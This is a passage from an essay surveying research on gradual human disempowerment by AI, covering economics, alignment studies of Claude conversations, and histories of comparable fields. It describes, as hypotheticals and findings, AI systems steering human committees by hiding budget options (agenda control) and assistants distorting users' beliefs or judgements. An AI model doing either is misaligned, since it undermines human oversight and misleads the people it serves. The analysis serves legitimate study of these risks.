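Patell replied that two states could still maintain welfare. His own model was an evolutionary one, but repeating this game gives some idea of how they could do it. Suppose that each government protects welfare until the other squeezes, and then squeezes every year afterwards. Over ten years, a government that squeezes from the start scores 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14, whereas it would have scored 30 if it had kept protecting welfare. As long as neither government knows when the contest will end, both may prefer to keep protecting their citizens.

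MacInnes and Patell could therefore both be right, since MacInnes claims that the pressure exists and has sometimes prevailed, and Patell claims that it need not always prevail. Which case applies to AI depends partly on how many states are serious competitors. If the United States and China were far ahead of the rest, the world might resemble the two-player game. With twenty serious competitors, it would be harder to punish one that squeezed its people without also threatening those that had kept to the arrangement.

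It also depends on whether the contest repeats. If one year's advantage in AI were enough to win permanently, the threat of later retaliation would deter nobody. And each government would need to see what the other was doing. A cut in education spending is fairly easy to notice, but a secret shift of AI systems from public services to military research might not be.

This work adds to the tax question that the source of a government's revenue may matter less than how a rival government spends its own. A government could receive all its money from AI firms, sincerely want to share it with citizens, and still cut their payments to keep up with the rival. Economists who model a single country would miss this.

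Yet both sides in the exchange ask whether states maintain their citizens' welfare, not whether citizens have influence. In Patell's stable outcome, governments might treat people well because of their arrangement with a rival, without voters having had any say in it. These models also treat each state as a single player with its own aims, so they cannot show how control over its decisions might pass from ministers to AI systems.

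### Aligning institutions as well as AI

On the tax question, alignment researchers would have to specify whose intentions an AI system should follow. An AI firm's directors could tell a system that follows instructions perfectly to reduce the firm's taxes. It would find every legal means of doing so and write persuasive letters to legislators. The system would be aligned with the firm, but citizens would lose the tax revenue that funds their income.

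In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues argue that researchers should simultaneously align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value, because operators' goals may conflict with everyone else's. The "stack" runs from individual users up through companies, markets and governments.

Much of the proposal concerns how to represent people's values. Economists often use a ranked list of preferences. The list might show that a citizen prefers a payment of $3,000 a month to one of $2,000, but not whether she would give up her vote for the difference, or whether she would regret it if she did. AI companies often use written instructions, but an instruction to "serve the public" leaves its meaning open to the system's interpretation. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that in Vancouver Lowe discussed the practical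 problems of both methods.

Edelman and colleagues instead want "thick models of value" with enough structure to distinguish what people lastingly care about from what they want at the moment, and to represent goods that people can enjoy only together. Their suggested uses include AI systems that negotiate for people and regulators that respond to democratic values. In the tax example, a finance ministry's AI system might report that citizens value having a say over the budget, even while they are satisfied with their payments.

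The full-stack alignment proposal raises a question that both economic models assume away: how a government would know what its citizens want once it had stopped depending on them. It offers much less on why such a government would want to know. A ministry that gains nothing from its citizens could ignore the report or decline to install the system. Full-stack alignment is a research programme and does not yet have results comparable to Ross's or Restrepo's that would help judge whether governments would adopt it. Political scientists would expect its hardest problems to lie in getting powerful organisations to accept limits on themselves.

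Other speakers in Vancouver worked on related problems. Fazl Barez asked which AI capabilities strengthen states against citizens and which strengthen citizens against states. Aviv Ovadya proposed upgrading democratic institutions, for example by giving people AI delegates. Tianyi Qiu studied feedback loops in which the output of language models influences what people write, and that writing in turn influences the models, until a belief becomes locked in. If such loops can change citizens' belief that they deserve a share of AI revenue, it matters who trains the models they talk to.

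### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Alignment researchers have records of what people say to AI systems, which economists and political scientists lack. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The paper uses "disempowerment" more narrowly than "Gradual Disempowerment" does, to mean something that may happen to one person in one conversation.

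The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace her own value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. They used AI to classify the conversations instead of reading each one. For example, if a citizen asks about a planned cut in her payments, the assistant might confirm her mistaken belief that a minister is persecuting her. It might tell her flatly that the cut is immoral when she has not made up her mind. Or it might write an entire angry letter, which she sends unchanged and later feels does not represent her.

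Severe cases were rare. The potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and they rose over the study period. Even a small rate can affect many people, since 1 in 1,300 would be about 77,000 conversations a day in a service with 100 million.

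Users also tended to rate conversations with more potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. This suggests that people may not object to losing some of their independence while it is happening, which matters for gradual disempowerment in the wider sense. A company that trains its systems to win approval could make the problem worse without meaning to.

The study is limited as evidence because it covers one company's assistant, an AI system classified the conversations, and most of the results concern what a conversation might lead to, since the researchers could rarely see what the user did next. It also measures only one of the ways citizens could lose influence over a government. In the last row of the invented tax figures above, workers provide 1 per cent of revenue and have almost no power to strike, and that would be equally true if every conversation with an AI system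 left them better informed and more independent. A low rate of harmful conversations is therefore very weak evidence that the state will go on needing its citizens.

### Who decides when AI joins the group

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician there, study what happens to human control when groups use AI to make decisions. Neither works mainly on training AI systems, but they ask whether people still control what machines do, which is close to alignment. Boudreaux describes three mechanisms from their model in the Homeland Security Newswire interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*

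Boudreaux's terms "disenfranchisement" and "AI enfranchisement" can be illustrated by a committee of nine people who decide each year how to spend the revenue from AI firms. Under disenfranchisement, the committee could leave most decisions to an AI system and meet only to discuss the rest. Under AI enfranchisement, it could admit AI systems as members. If ten of them joined and voted together, they could outvote the nine people even when the nine all agreed.

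The last mechanism is agenda control, which Boudreaux considers the most subtle. Suppose an AI system reviews a hundred possible budgets and shows a committee the three it considers best, none of which raises payments to citizens. Only people vote, and they do so freely, so the minutes record a human decision. But the committee members never saw the other 97 budgets and may not know that any would have raised the payments. Political scientists have long studied how committee chairs and party leaders use the same power. Colleagues who understand the alternatives can usually question a human chair, but a committee that relies on AI for all its information might not know what to ask.

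Boudreaux suggests watching several trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI system handles. A finance ministry could record these fairly easily, but they would sometimes be hard to interpret. Officials might override fewer recommendations because they had stopped thinking, or because the recommendations had improved. One way to tell the difference would be to insert a few deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the officials caught.

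Boudreaux stresses that each decision to delegate may be reasonable and that the danger lies in the combined effect of thousands or millions of them. This argument is much closer to "Gradual Disempowerment" than the study of conversations is, because it concerns institutions and change over time. It also describes how control could pass to AI inside a government, which the models of competition between states leave out.

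Yet citizens can lose control even while humans keep it. Nine ministers who read all hundred budgets and overrule their AI system every week might still vote to end the payments, because they no longer need the recipients. Human agency would be intact by the measures Boudreaux suggests, because those measures track whether any people are deciding. They don't track whether the people in charge have to listen to everyone else, which is what the tax question is about.

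### How the approaches compare

*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best available plan for a good future after AGI as, basically, "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Alignment researchers can study whether the AI gives honest advice, and political scientists can study whether property rights hold. Most of the economic models discussed here assume that they do. A full answer to the tax question would have to replace that assumption with an estimate of how likely a government is to protect its citizens' property and payments once it no longer needs those citizens.

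| Approach | Its version of the tax question | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of full automation (Restrepo) | How much income would come from work? | The fall in the labour share and the loss of the power to strike | Who enforces property rights when machines do the policing |
| Optimal taxation (Korinek and Lockwood) | Which taxes should replace those on work? | How much revenue is available and at what cost to growth | Why the government would go on sharing it |
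| Rentier-state theory (Ross; Haber and Menaldo) | Does a state that does not need taxpayers answer to them? | Evidence from many countries over long periods | AI soldiers and officials, and firms that can bargain with the state |
| Competition between states (MacInnes and colleagues; Patell) | Can a state afford to treat its citizens well? | Pressure from rivals, and conditions under which states may resist it | Whether citizens have influence as well as welfare |
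| Full-stack alignment (Edelman and colleagues) | Do AI systems and institutions act on what people value? | Conflicts between a firm's goals and everyone else's | Why powerful institutions would agree to it |
| Study of conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Does AI weaken people's own judgement? | Measured rates in real use, and users' approval of harmful conversations | Taxes, votes and the state's need for citizens |
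| Group decisions (Boudreaux and Moon) | Do people still make the government's decisions? | Gradual delegation and control of the agenda | Whether the people who decide answer to everyone else |

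## How a question spread across disciplines gets neglected

One approach to the tax question often covers what another omits, so studies in separate disciplines might together provide a full answer without anyone founding a field.

Gradual disempowerment could be neglected if its study is divided among existing disciplines. Perhaps nobody will fund research on the whole process. Researchers may study each system carefully without measuring how it affects the others. And "disempowerment" may come to mean something different in each discipline, so that the findings cannot be combined. This argument is mostly a reconstruction, and Kulveit and colleagues make only part of it when they warn that the risk may come from complex interactions between systems that earlier researchers studied in isolation.

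### Nobody pays for the whole

Suppose a study of how the economy, the state and culture affect one another would cost $5 million, and its results would be worth $3 million each to economics, political science and the study of culture. The study is worth doing because its total value is $9 million, but a discipline that paid for it alone would lose $2 million. Each discipline does better to spend its money on a smaller question of its own, even if it has no prejudice against interdisciplinary work.

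A funder responsible for every discipline would count the whole $9 million. Such funders exist, but a shared budget may not be enough, since proposals that combined distant fields still did worse in the Australian Research Council's competition.

AI companies have money and data, but Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that their safety commitments address acute catastrophes and leave out slower, more systemic harms. He asked what a company is supposed to do if everyone gets an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. Many of the people he talks to agree that gradual disempowerment is a huge problem, but they can't see how a single company could deal with it. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks the capabilities of robots, told CBS News that solving it would take "a whole-of-society approach", and that many people feel powerless as a result.

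### Links that nobody measures

Even well-funded studies of each system could give the wrong answer if the systems affect one another strongly. One system can keep another in check, as a state does by regulating a market, but Kulveit and colleagues offer several reasons why this might not happen. Influence between systems can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy can move the problem elsewhere, since a state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they read and hear. The same incentives to replace people also operate in all three systems at once.

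A toy model with invented numbers shows how separate studies could miss the danger. Suppose that something reduces human influence in the economy, the state or culture. On its own, each system keeps 0.8 of the loss from one period to the next, so it recovers, and after ten periods only about 11 per cent of the loss remains. Now suppose that each system also passes 0.15 of its loss to each of the others:

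next loss in the economy = 0.8 × loss in the economy + 0.15 × loss in the state + 0.15 × loss in culture

The state and culture follow the same rule. If all three start with a loss of 1, each has a loss of 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1 in the next period. Each loss keeps growing by 10% per period and reaches about 2.6 after ten periods.

The growth is harder to spot if the loss begins in only one system. In this table, the economy starts with a loss of 1 and the other two with none.

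| Period | Economy without links | Economy with links | State and culture with links (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

An economist who watched for four periods would see the loss shrink to 0.61 and might reasonably conclude that the economy was recovering, only more slowly than she had expected. After that, the state and culture feed more loss back into the economy than it sheds, and by the twelfth period the loss is larger than it was at the start.

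Studying two systems together would not help her, because a shared loss would then be multiplied by 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 and shrink. Someone who did a first-rate study of any pair, such as the economy and the state, would find that pair stable. Scholars already study pairs, as political economists do, but in the model only someone who examined all three systems would discover that the loss grows.

The result depends on the links. If each link were 0.05 instead of 0.15, a loss common to all three systems would shrink by a tenth each period, and it would grow only if the links were above 0.1. Jedlička expects losses to provoke resistance, so the links could also be negative. If each were −0.15, a common loss would halve every period. Each system affects the other two, which makes six links, and nobody seems to have estimated any of them for gradual disempowerment.

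The model shows that sound studies of the parts can miss growth in the whole, but not that real societies behave this way. Nobody knows how to measure a loss of influence over culture in the same units as a loss of influence over the state. Real links would change as people noticed the losses and passed laws, or as AI improved. Losses in the model can grow forever, but people cannot lose more than all of their influence. The model also leaves out whether people could regain lost influence. It may understate the danger, because it assumes a single shock. Under a steady pressure that added 0.1 every period, even a system with no links would settle at a lasting loss of 0.5.

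Recent writing on the links between culture, politics and the economy mostly describes them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process begins with culture. Misaligned culture produces misaligned politics and then misaligned regulation of the economy, which speeds up AI adoption and further damages culture. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections, citing a single work from 2014. Even if that is right, it supports only the link from culture to politics. Sahoo instead describes people losing influence in all three systems at the same time. If culture comes first, measures of cultural change should move before economic and political ones, but checking this would require data on all three over the same years.

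Models of linked systems can be more careful than this. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) connects human cognitive capacity, the quality of the data that people and machines produce, and the capability of AI models. Capacity, H, changes at the rate:

a × (1 − u) − b × u × H + r

Here u is how far people hand their thinking over to AI, r is the contribution of measures such as education, a is the speed of learning, and b is the speed of decline. If people hand over everything, capacity settles at r ÷ b instead of falling to zero. The equation therefore allows for the recovery that Sahoo's left out. But the model contains no government or market, so it cannot show whether losses in one would spread to the other.

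Kulveit and colleagues suggest studying the links directly, for example by examining AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, looking for early signs of feedback loops, and comparing earlier technological changes. A political scientist could use existing methods to study AI in lobbying, which would give her an estimate for one of the six links.

### What "disempowerment" has come to mean

In the 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This includes "relative disempowerment", in which people may be rich but direct less and less of the economy, and "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Both terms describe what people can do collectively.

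In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues instead call an individual disempowered if their beliefs, value judgements or actions have been distorted. By this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values.

The October 2026 article by CBS News opens with people handing over tasks and losing skills until they are mere thoughtless "approvers". It reports warnings that the decline of skills and critical thinking is an existential danger. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, worries that people who stop practising a skill will lose it, and that nobody will then be able to fix an AI system that fails. The article combines this concern with an explanation of Kulveit's argument about states that no longer need their citizens, but a reader could easily come away thinking that the remedy is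 to keep practising.

Sharma and colleagues reject treating lost skills as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has, in their view, lost a skill but not power. They also distinguish their definition from the 2025 one, which they describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both papers, so the change of meaning was deliberate.

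*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as a danger in armed forces, where human control might decline too subtly for anyone to notice in time. It adds that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines the term, even for military systems alone.

The question gets neglected partly because gradual disempowerment is hard to measure. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases. A sharp fall might mean that people had become too isolated and socially incompetent to meet. But it might also mean that public health had made a breakthrough, or that people found life among machines more fulfilling. He concluded that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". Researchers who want results will naturally study things they can count, such as conversations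 or medical errors.

### Whether findings on one meaning bear on another

We can learn little from research on skills about whether people will lose their influence. The hammer makers in the CBS article could lose their jobs to cheaper robots without losing any skill. The evidence on skills is also uncertain. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* describes a study in which doctors became worse at finding precancerous growths during colonoscopies after three months of using an AI tool. But the study was observational and did not follow individual doctors. Another study found that AI raised cancer detection by about 20 per cent.

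Lost skills matter mainly for whether people could regain influence. A government that wanted to take decisions back from AI would need officials who could still make them. Research on how quickly skills fade and how long retraining takes would therefore help show whether disempowerment could be permanent, but not how it starts.

Sharma and colleagues propose a link between individual judgement and the wider process of gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If these teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well than work done by people alone, a growing share of important work would drift away from human values despite a person taking part in all of it.

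This is a useful hypothesis, but the study offers little support for the economic part of it. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did roughly 5 per cent of those on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use, the rate was below 1 per cent. The problem was therefore rarest in the conversations most like paid work. The higher rates are more relevant to culture, and perhaps to how people vote, but the study did not track how users voted or what they did at work.

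A more mathematical account of individual judgement is also limited to one person and her adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who follows an AI adviser with a certain probability and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. That probability rises as she uses the adviser and falls when she stops, so an adviser that influences her now can influence her more later, much as losses build up in the linked systems. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes neither the suggested route nor her usual one.

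The three kinds of research can inform one another only if someone supplies the missing steps between them. Without those steps, a funder who searched for "disempowerment" would find a growing literature and might wrongly conclude that the subject was being adequately studied.

### How many people work on it

The available figures are rough. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control and that the number for many other risks is "in the tens", but it gives no figure for gradual disempowerment. Thirty-one people spoke at the three post-AGI workshops, which also suggests that tens rather than hundreds of people work on the problem. However, many of the speakers mainly work on something else, and other researchers never spoke there.

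In a separate profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours names four organisations where people might do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which led the work on the 2025 paper; Forethought; Rethink Priorities; and Coefficient Giving, a major funder. The profile gives no headcount or budget for any of them, and no one seems to have published an estimate of how much money goes to the subject.

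Such an estimate would be hard to make because neighbouring subjects overlap with this one. In June 2026 the careers pages of 80,000 Hours listed gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities" but extreme power concentration among "core problems". *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing the organisation's profile of power concentration, treats gradual disempowerment as part of that subject. It also includes coups that use AI and the "intelligence curse", in which the powerful stop investing in people they no longer need. The post's author wishes people better understood the relative importance of these dangers. A grant for research on power concentration might therefore pay for work on gradual disempowerment, or only for work on coups.

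Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that nobody is against better institutions, so they are "not neglected in that sense". He thinks people neglect a more radical kind of design, which would use language models as a new tool and take seriously the possibility that there may be no good outcome without it. He considers aligning civilisation even more underinvested in, in relative terms, than the risk of losing control to hostile AI, though he added that it is "way harder to make progress on".

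Many thousands of scholars already contribute if the field includes research on accountability and good government, but very few do if it includes only work on a world that no longer needs human labour. When Duvenaud gave the interview, he and his coauthors were working with Gideon Futerman, a scholar in the AI safety training programme MATS, on a detailed account of how people could lose control despite having aligned AI. The 2025 paper's central claim is that this could happen, and Duvenaud said they had only just started thinking about it.

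A problem that few researchers study is not necessarily neglected, since others may have considered it and chosen to work on something else. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers gradual disempowerment within its scope, but its team disagrees about how valuable the work would be. One member, who believed that two colleagues were pretty worried, was less convinced. This member thought that people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and act, particularly with help from AI. The member also thought that the likelier outcomes might be strange rather than terrible, and that the terrible ones would be hard to prevent.

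A critic replied that foreseeing a social dilemma is often not enough to stop it. The critic also objected to the assumption that other people will address any real problem. Economists could make that assumption about political scientists, and both could make it about AI companies. The doubt about whether anyone can steer the outcome is harder to answer, because a neglected subject can still be a poor use of a researcher's time. The critic answered that it might take a lot of work to find out what could help.

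### Diffusion as a sign of success

A defender of the lens could say that this apparent neglect is actually success. Ideas often spread by losing their separate identity, as behavioural economics did when mainstream economists adopted it. Gradual disempowerment has spread quickly for an idea from 2025. Researchers have applied it to armed forces and cultural policy, and *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, was a poster at ICML in 2026. If economists and sociologists absorbed the idea so thoroughly that nobody needed the name, the people who proposed it should welcome that.

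Counting the papers that use the term "gradual disempowerment" is a poor way to measure progress on the question. The count would miss Restrepo's chapter, which gives an exact account of how workers could lose the power to strike, and the decades of work political scientists did on oil states before the term was in use. It would also include the study of conversations, which is good research on a different question.

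A better sign of success would be results from one discipline that change what people in another believe. For example, economists should be more confident in their predictions about income after AGI if there is evidence that governments keep their promises to citizens they do not need, and less confident if there is evidence that governments break them. So far, empirical researchers have mostly taken up AI's effect on individual users, which a single team with the right data can measure. The links between systems are mostly asserted without being tested.

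Six teams in different disciplines could each estimate one of the links between systems and publish the result as an ordinary journal article. But somebody would have to combine the results, and the measures proposed so far have no common scale. Those proposed by Kulveit and colleagues include AI's share of national income, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Each is a reasonable measure of one system, but nobody has worked out how many percentage points of AI's income share equal one unit of legal complexity.

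## What happened to comparable research areas

Researchers in other areas have tried both founding a new field and working within an established discipline. Their experiences suggest some drawbacks of each option, but don't settle which is better for gradual disempowerment. No one seems to have published a comparison between these areas and gradual disempowerment, so the lessons drawn here are inferences.

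| Area | What its founders built | Who paid | How long it took | Did the established discipline change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental economics | A journal and an association within economics | Funders interested in regulating pollution | Journal in 1974, association in 1979 | Yes, but it took only the ideas that fitted |
| Ecological economics | A separate society and journal | A Swedish foundation at first, then others | Six years from the first meeting to the society | Little sign of it |
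| Behavioural economics | A research programme and a summer school for economists | Two American foundations | Ten years to the summer school, 18 to a Nobel prize | Yes, though unevenly |
| AI safety | Institutes and online forums, then teams in AI companies | Private donors, then the companies | About 16 years to a research agenda that suited machine learning | Yes, where researchers could run tests on a model |
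| Global priorities research | An institute at Oxford | Private donors | Seven years, and then it closed | Some papers in philosophy, fewer in economics |

### Environmental economics stays inside

Environmental economists treat pollution as a cost that market prices leave out, and estimate it with the ordinary methods of economics. One researcher remembers that the subject had only about 12 books in its early days, and that everybody knew who had written them. Røpke (2004), whose history of ecological economics also covers this mainstream rival, attributes its growth to the demand for research that came with public regulation. Its researchers founded the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* (JEEM) in 1974 and an association in 1979, and new money paid for research groups at several American universities. They remained economists throughout, which shows that a lens can have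 its own journal and still be part of its discipline.

However, economics did not take up everything the early researchers offered. In 1969 Robert Ayres and Allen Kneese published an article in the *American Economic Review*, one of the discipline's leading journals, about what happens to the materials an economy uses. Materials do not vanish when people consume the products made from them, so they must eventually return to nature as waste. Pollution is therefore a normal result of all production rather than an occasional market failure.

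A 1976 survey of environmental economics called this work very important, but a similar survey in 1992 mentioned the approach only in a note. Herman Daly, an economist who shared this view of nature, once asked Kneese what had become of the article, and Kneese replied, "nothing, it disappeared". Kneese had been in a better position than most people to prevent that, because he was one of the first two editors of the Journal of Environmental Economics and Management.

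According to Røpke, environmental economists in the 1970s and 1980s concentrated on valuing environmental benefits and choosing between policies such as taxes and permits. Both questions fitted existing theory. Something similar could happen to the study of gradual disempowerment. Economists might study the fall in wages very well, because they have models of wages, but leave out how it affects citizens' influence over the state.

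### Ecological economics leaves

Daly preferred to change economics from inside, but he gave up after years of trying, partly because he and mainstream resource economists disagreed about fundamentals at a 1978 conference. Ecological economists see the economy as a part of nature that takes in energy and materials and gives off waste, so they think its material growth must have limits.

Swedish ecologists took the first step towards a separate field. In 1982 AnnMari Jansson, a zoologist by training, helped to organise a meeting of ecologists and economists near Stockholm, with money from a Wallenberg foundation. Some of the famous economists who came did not contribute papers. A meeting in Barcelona in 1987 went much better, and many of its 38 participants discovered that others shared views they had held more or less alone. The Barcelona meeting had not many more participants than the post-AGI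 workshops have had speakers. The International Society for Ecological Economics followed in 1988, and the first issue of the journal *Ecological Economics* appeared in February 1989. Its publisher, Elsevier, had encouraged the founders to create the society because it thought the journal would do better with one behind it.

The timing was good, since public interest in the environment was rising. The society grew from fewer than 300 members in 1989 to more than 1,600 by 1994, according to Røpke's *Trends in the development of ecological economics* (2005). Robert Costanza, its first president and the journal's first editor, raised much of the money from foundations. After several booms and busts, membership had reached 3,049 by 2011, according to *Institutions and History of Ecological Economics* (2011), a blog post by the economist David Stern.

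Ecological economics soon had to decide how to treat mainstream economics. The Swedish ecologists had wanted economists as partners because politicians listened to them. Carl Folke, one of the ecologists, thought anthropologists or political scientists might have helped them understand society better but would have had little effect on policy. The ecologists therefore welcomed mainstream economists, several of whom joined the journal's editorial board. Other members of the field thought mainstream economics was a large part of the problem. The two sides were still arguing in 2004, when the society gave its main prize to two mainstream environmental economists.

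Members who left the discipline also remained subject to its referees. Røpke observes that most of them needed other journals and funders to accept their work to publish enough and get grants. Mainstream economists had a strong position among the reviewers, so cooperating with them was safer than cooperating with marginal groups. Someone who founds a field of gradual disempowerment to escape hostile reviewers might still face them.

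### Who cited whom

Citations give a rough measure of whether the two groups of economists read each other's work. *Environmental and ecological economics* (Ma and Stern, 2005) examined the references in every article that JEEM and *Ecological Economics* published between 1994 and 2003.

| | Articles in JEEM | Articles in *Ecological Economics* |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 11,957 | 33,838 |
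| References to the other journal | 54 (0.5%) | 773 (2.3%) |
| References to their own journal | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Share of the journal's incoming citations that came from itself | 11.9% | 31.9% |

The separation between ecological and mainstream economists came more from mainstream economists not reading the new journal, *Ecological Economics*, than from ecological economists reading only their own. Ecological economists cited the mainstream journal about five times as often as mainstream economists cited *Ecological Economics*, even after adjusting for the much larger number of references ecological economists made. Nearly a third of the citations to *Ecological Economics* came from its own articles, but a smaller share of the references in those articles went to their own journal than was the case for the mainstream journal.

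It was also shrinking. In 2003 alone, 19.9 per cent of citations to *Ecological Economics* came from the journal itself, and more than a quarter of JEEM's 54 references to it date from that year. Some of the early figure probably reflects the journal's age, since a young journal has few outside readers.

Ma and Stern found that authors in JEEM and *Ecological Economics* shared 12 of the 20 journals they each cited most. The individual articles they cited overlapped much less. Only four articles were among both the 31 that JEEM authors cited most and the 26 that *Ecological Economics* authors cited most. Thirteen articles on the JEEM list were about valuing things that have no market price, compared with three on the other list.

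The 1969 article by Ayres and Kneese, which Kneese said had disappeared, was the third most cited article in *Ecological Economics*, with 34 citations, but it did not get the ten citations in JEEM needed to make that journal's list. This is about the best evidence in any of these histories for founding a field, because a separate community kept using an important idea that the discipline had published and then dropped.

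Economists did not return to the idea even though it remained in use. *Influential Publications in Ecological Economics Revisited* (Costanza, Howarth and colleagues, 2015) repeated the earlier analysis for 2004 to 2014. In 2003, three of the 20 journals cited most often in *Ecological Economics* were general economics journals. In the later period, none were, and the mainstream environmental journals had also fallen in the ranking. Journals on energy, conservation and environmental management had taken their place.

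Over the same years the journal's outside readership grew. Its most influential papers were cited on average about five times as often in the Web of Science as in *Ecological Economics*. The most cited paper, on the cost of invasive species in the United States, had 1,113 citations in the Web of Science and only 27 in the journal. Papers about the foundations of ecological economics fell from about 17 to about 4 per cent of the citations to influential articles. Papers on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, accounted for about a third.

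Costanza and colleagues are insiders, since both Costanza and Howarth have edited the journal. They present these results as signs of a maturing field, but warn that changes in editors and in the number of rival journals could explain some of them. Any ranking also depends on which journals it covers. When Andreas Hoepner and three others pooled articles from 14 environmental journals, as Stern describes in *New Citation Analysis of Environmental and Ecological Economics* (2012), Costanza ranked only 61st among the most influential authors. Spash objected that most of the 14 journals were mainstream, which gave mainstream work more weight.

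The Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics* calls the field a "political and academic dead end". Environmental scientists have cited its work thousands of times, which is hard to reconcile with an academic dead end, but the verdict is fairer on Daly's original aim of changing economics. Gradual disempowerment researchers could easily find readers in machine learning, where their workshops already take place, but fail in the same way to reach economists and political scientists.

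Environmental economics and ecological economics are a poor guide to the study of gradual disempowerment because both had something to measure. Environmental economists could count tonnes of a pollutant, and regulators wanted their estimates. Ecological economists could describe both a forest and a factory as flows of energy and matter. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment have no such common unit, and no regulator is asking them for measurements.

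### Behavioural economics enters economics

Behavioural economists use psychology to study how people actually make choices. In 1979, before any foundation had a programme for such work, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published their best-known theory of choice in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal. Economics was therefore at least open to an unusual paper from outsiders, but a single article did not give economists a reason to change their own research.

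The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation then supported the area through a joint programme, which Heukelom (2012), in *A Sense of Mission*, dates to 1984–1992. He argues that the money was relatively modest and mattered less than the sense of common mission the programme gave Kahneman, Tversky, the economist Richard Thaler and their associates. He attributes this partly to American foundations' habit of picking a few scientists and supporting them until they succeed, and partly to careful management by the programme's director, Eric Wanner.

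Wanner, a psychologist, had started the programme at the Sloan Foundation. AAPSS's *About Eric Wanner* records that he became president of the Russell Sage Foundation in 1986, so the programme gained a second funder when he moved. Few research areas have a backer who continues to support them after changing employers.

Economists gave the newcomers a hard time. In an interview on a Russell Sage Foundation history page, Wanner recalled a 1986 conference at the University of Chicago where the finance economists "were out to kill them". He remembered some of the papers as attempts to laugh behavioural finance out of existence. This is one side's account, given long afterwards, and the interviewer had to correct the year. But the leading critics did attend and write papers in reply, which not all of the famous economists at the 1982 meeting near Stockholm had done.

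Most universities did not teach behavioural economics in the early 1990s, so its leaders next turned to training. In 1994 they began a two-week summer school for doctoral students from around the world. The students then went home to finish doctorates in economics and could apply for ordinary economics jobs. The Russell Sage Foundation still funds a two-week summer institute, along with small grants for doctoral students and recent graduates.

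Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and Thaler in 2017. Even so, economists took up behavioural economics unevenly. The NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior* says that many economics departments still give the subject less room in their core courses than its growth justifies, and that few macroeconomists use it. NOMIS had a reason to emphasise this gap, because it was describing a project meant to help fill it. But the complaint is consistent with the low position the American Economic Association gave behavioural economics in its list of specialties.

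The biggest difference between behavioural economics and the study of gradual disempowerment is that behavioural economists could run experiments. In one of the most famous, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to 22 of 44 students, chosen at random, and let them all trade. About half of the 22 students who valued the mugs most should have started without one, so standard theory predicted around 11 sales. None of the four rounds of trading produced more than four, mostly because owners wanted about twice as much for a mug as other students would pay. Sceptical economists could quickly repeat the experiment with their own students.

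Researchers cannot remove a state's need for its citizens to see how the state responds, and experiments such as Paler's in Indonesia test only how citizens respond. A foundation could copy other parts of the behavioural economics programme more easily. It could choose a few economists and political scientists, support them for a decade and run a summer school for their students. It would have to find people who have a record as strong as Kahneman and Tversky's and want the job.

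### AI safety moves into machine learning

AI safety developed differently because its founders started far outside the discipline they needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters set up the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and from 2009 much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum. Private donors paid for most of this. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which used it to fund researchers in universities and elsewhere.

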